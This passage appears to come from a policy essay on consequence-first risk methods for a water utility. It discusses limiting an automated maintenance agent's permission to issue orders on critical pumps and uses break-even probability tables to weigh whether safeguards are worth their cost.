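The water utility's forecast is fairly easy to make compliant. The control network can send usage figures out to the forecasting firm, and the scheduling program can reject any schedule that would let the hilltop reservoir fall below half full. This rule is ordinary code, so an engineer can test it completely.

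The maintenance agent is a harder case. Most of its work orders concern painting, greasing and leaking valves, where a mistake wastes a trip. An order to dismantle the hilltop district's only pump is a safety decision, because people at the clinic could die. The utility can list the pumps that have no standby and withdraw the agent's permission to issue orders for them. This is a better use of the engineers' time than approving every order, since people who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them.

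The principles cover what an operator should build, but not how much of it is enough. For example, two utilities could both claim to have human oversight when one has an engineer on duty all night and the other staffs a phone line only until 6 p.m.

### How much protection is worth buying

Consequence-first methods can help with one of the problems GAO found, that agencies failed to match remedies to risks. GAO suggests this happened partly because agencies hadn't first evaluated the level of risk. But the hilltop example matched five safeguards to two routes without any level of risk, so an agency that lacks likelihoods can still match remedies to risks. Its assessment would still fall short on the likelihood and the level of risk, and those gaps cause practical problems.

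One limitation is that the method gives managers no way to decide when further protection is no longer worth buying. Suppose the standby pump costs $300,000 and lasts 20 years. If the two-day outage has a 1% chance each year, the pump prevents 42,000 person-hours without water over its life, on average, at about $7 each, ignoring interest. If the chance is 0.01%, it prevents 420, at about $714 each. The pump is probably a bargain in the first case but not in the second, and the four phases give managers no way to determine which case applies.

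Governments can partly assess whether a safeguard is worth its cost by calculating how likely the event would have to be for the safeguard to pay for itself. This requires a value for an hour without water, say $50 per person. The portable-pump contract costs $5,000 a year and reduces the harm from 210,000 person-hours to 20,000.

| Purchase | Harm prevented per event | Cost per year | Worth buying if the event is likelier than |
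|---|---|---|---|
| Portable-pump contract | 190,000 person-hours, or $9.5 million | $5,000 | Once in 1,900 years |
| Standby pump, with no contract | 210,000 person-hours, or $10.5 million | $15,000 | Once in 700 years |
| Standby pump, on top of the contract | 20,000 person-hours, or $1 million | $15,000 | Once in 67 years |

To use this table, the managers only need to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold. The contract is an easy decision because a stolen login could cause a two-day outage, and few people would insist that such an outage is rarer than once in 1,900 years. Whether to add the standby pump is much less clear. Placing a higher value on the clinic's patients would make buying easier to justify in all three cases.

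The other drawback is that a method built around the worst events misses frequent small ones. If a corroded main bursts three times a year and leaves 1,000 people without water for three hours each time, it causes 9,000 person-hours of harm a year. Each burst causes only 3,000 person-hours, well below the limit of 20,000, so the main never appears on the list of unacceptable events. The two-day outage is on the list, but because it happens only once in 700 years, its expected harm is just 300 person-hours a year. A utility that spent its whole budget on the listed events could leave its customers worse off in nearly every year.

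Some managers would accept that, because a city can cope with burst mains but might not cope with several days without water. That preference is legitimate, but the choice of threshold hides it. The burst main would count with a threshold of 3,000 person-hours but not with one of 5,000.

The worst case has no natural limit either. An attacker could wreck the pumps during a drought, during a fire, or while the electricity company is also under attack. Each added condition makes the event worse and rarer, and a method that leaves out likelihood gives no reason to stop adding them. In practice the team sets a limit, and so makes a rough judgement of probability without writing it down.

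Sector agencies could record these judgements without waiting for better attack statistics. For each remedy, they could give the break-even probability and state whether they believe the true figure is higher or lower, and why. An agency may be able to defend "more than once in 1,900 years" even if it can't defend an estimate of 2%.
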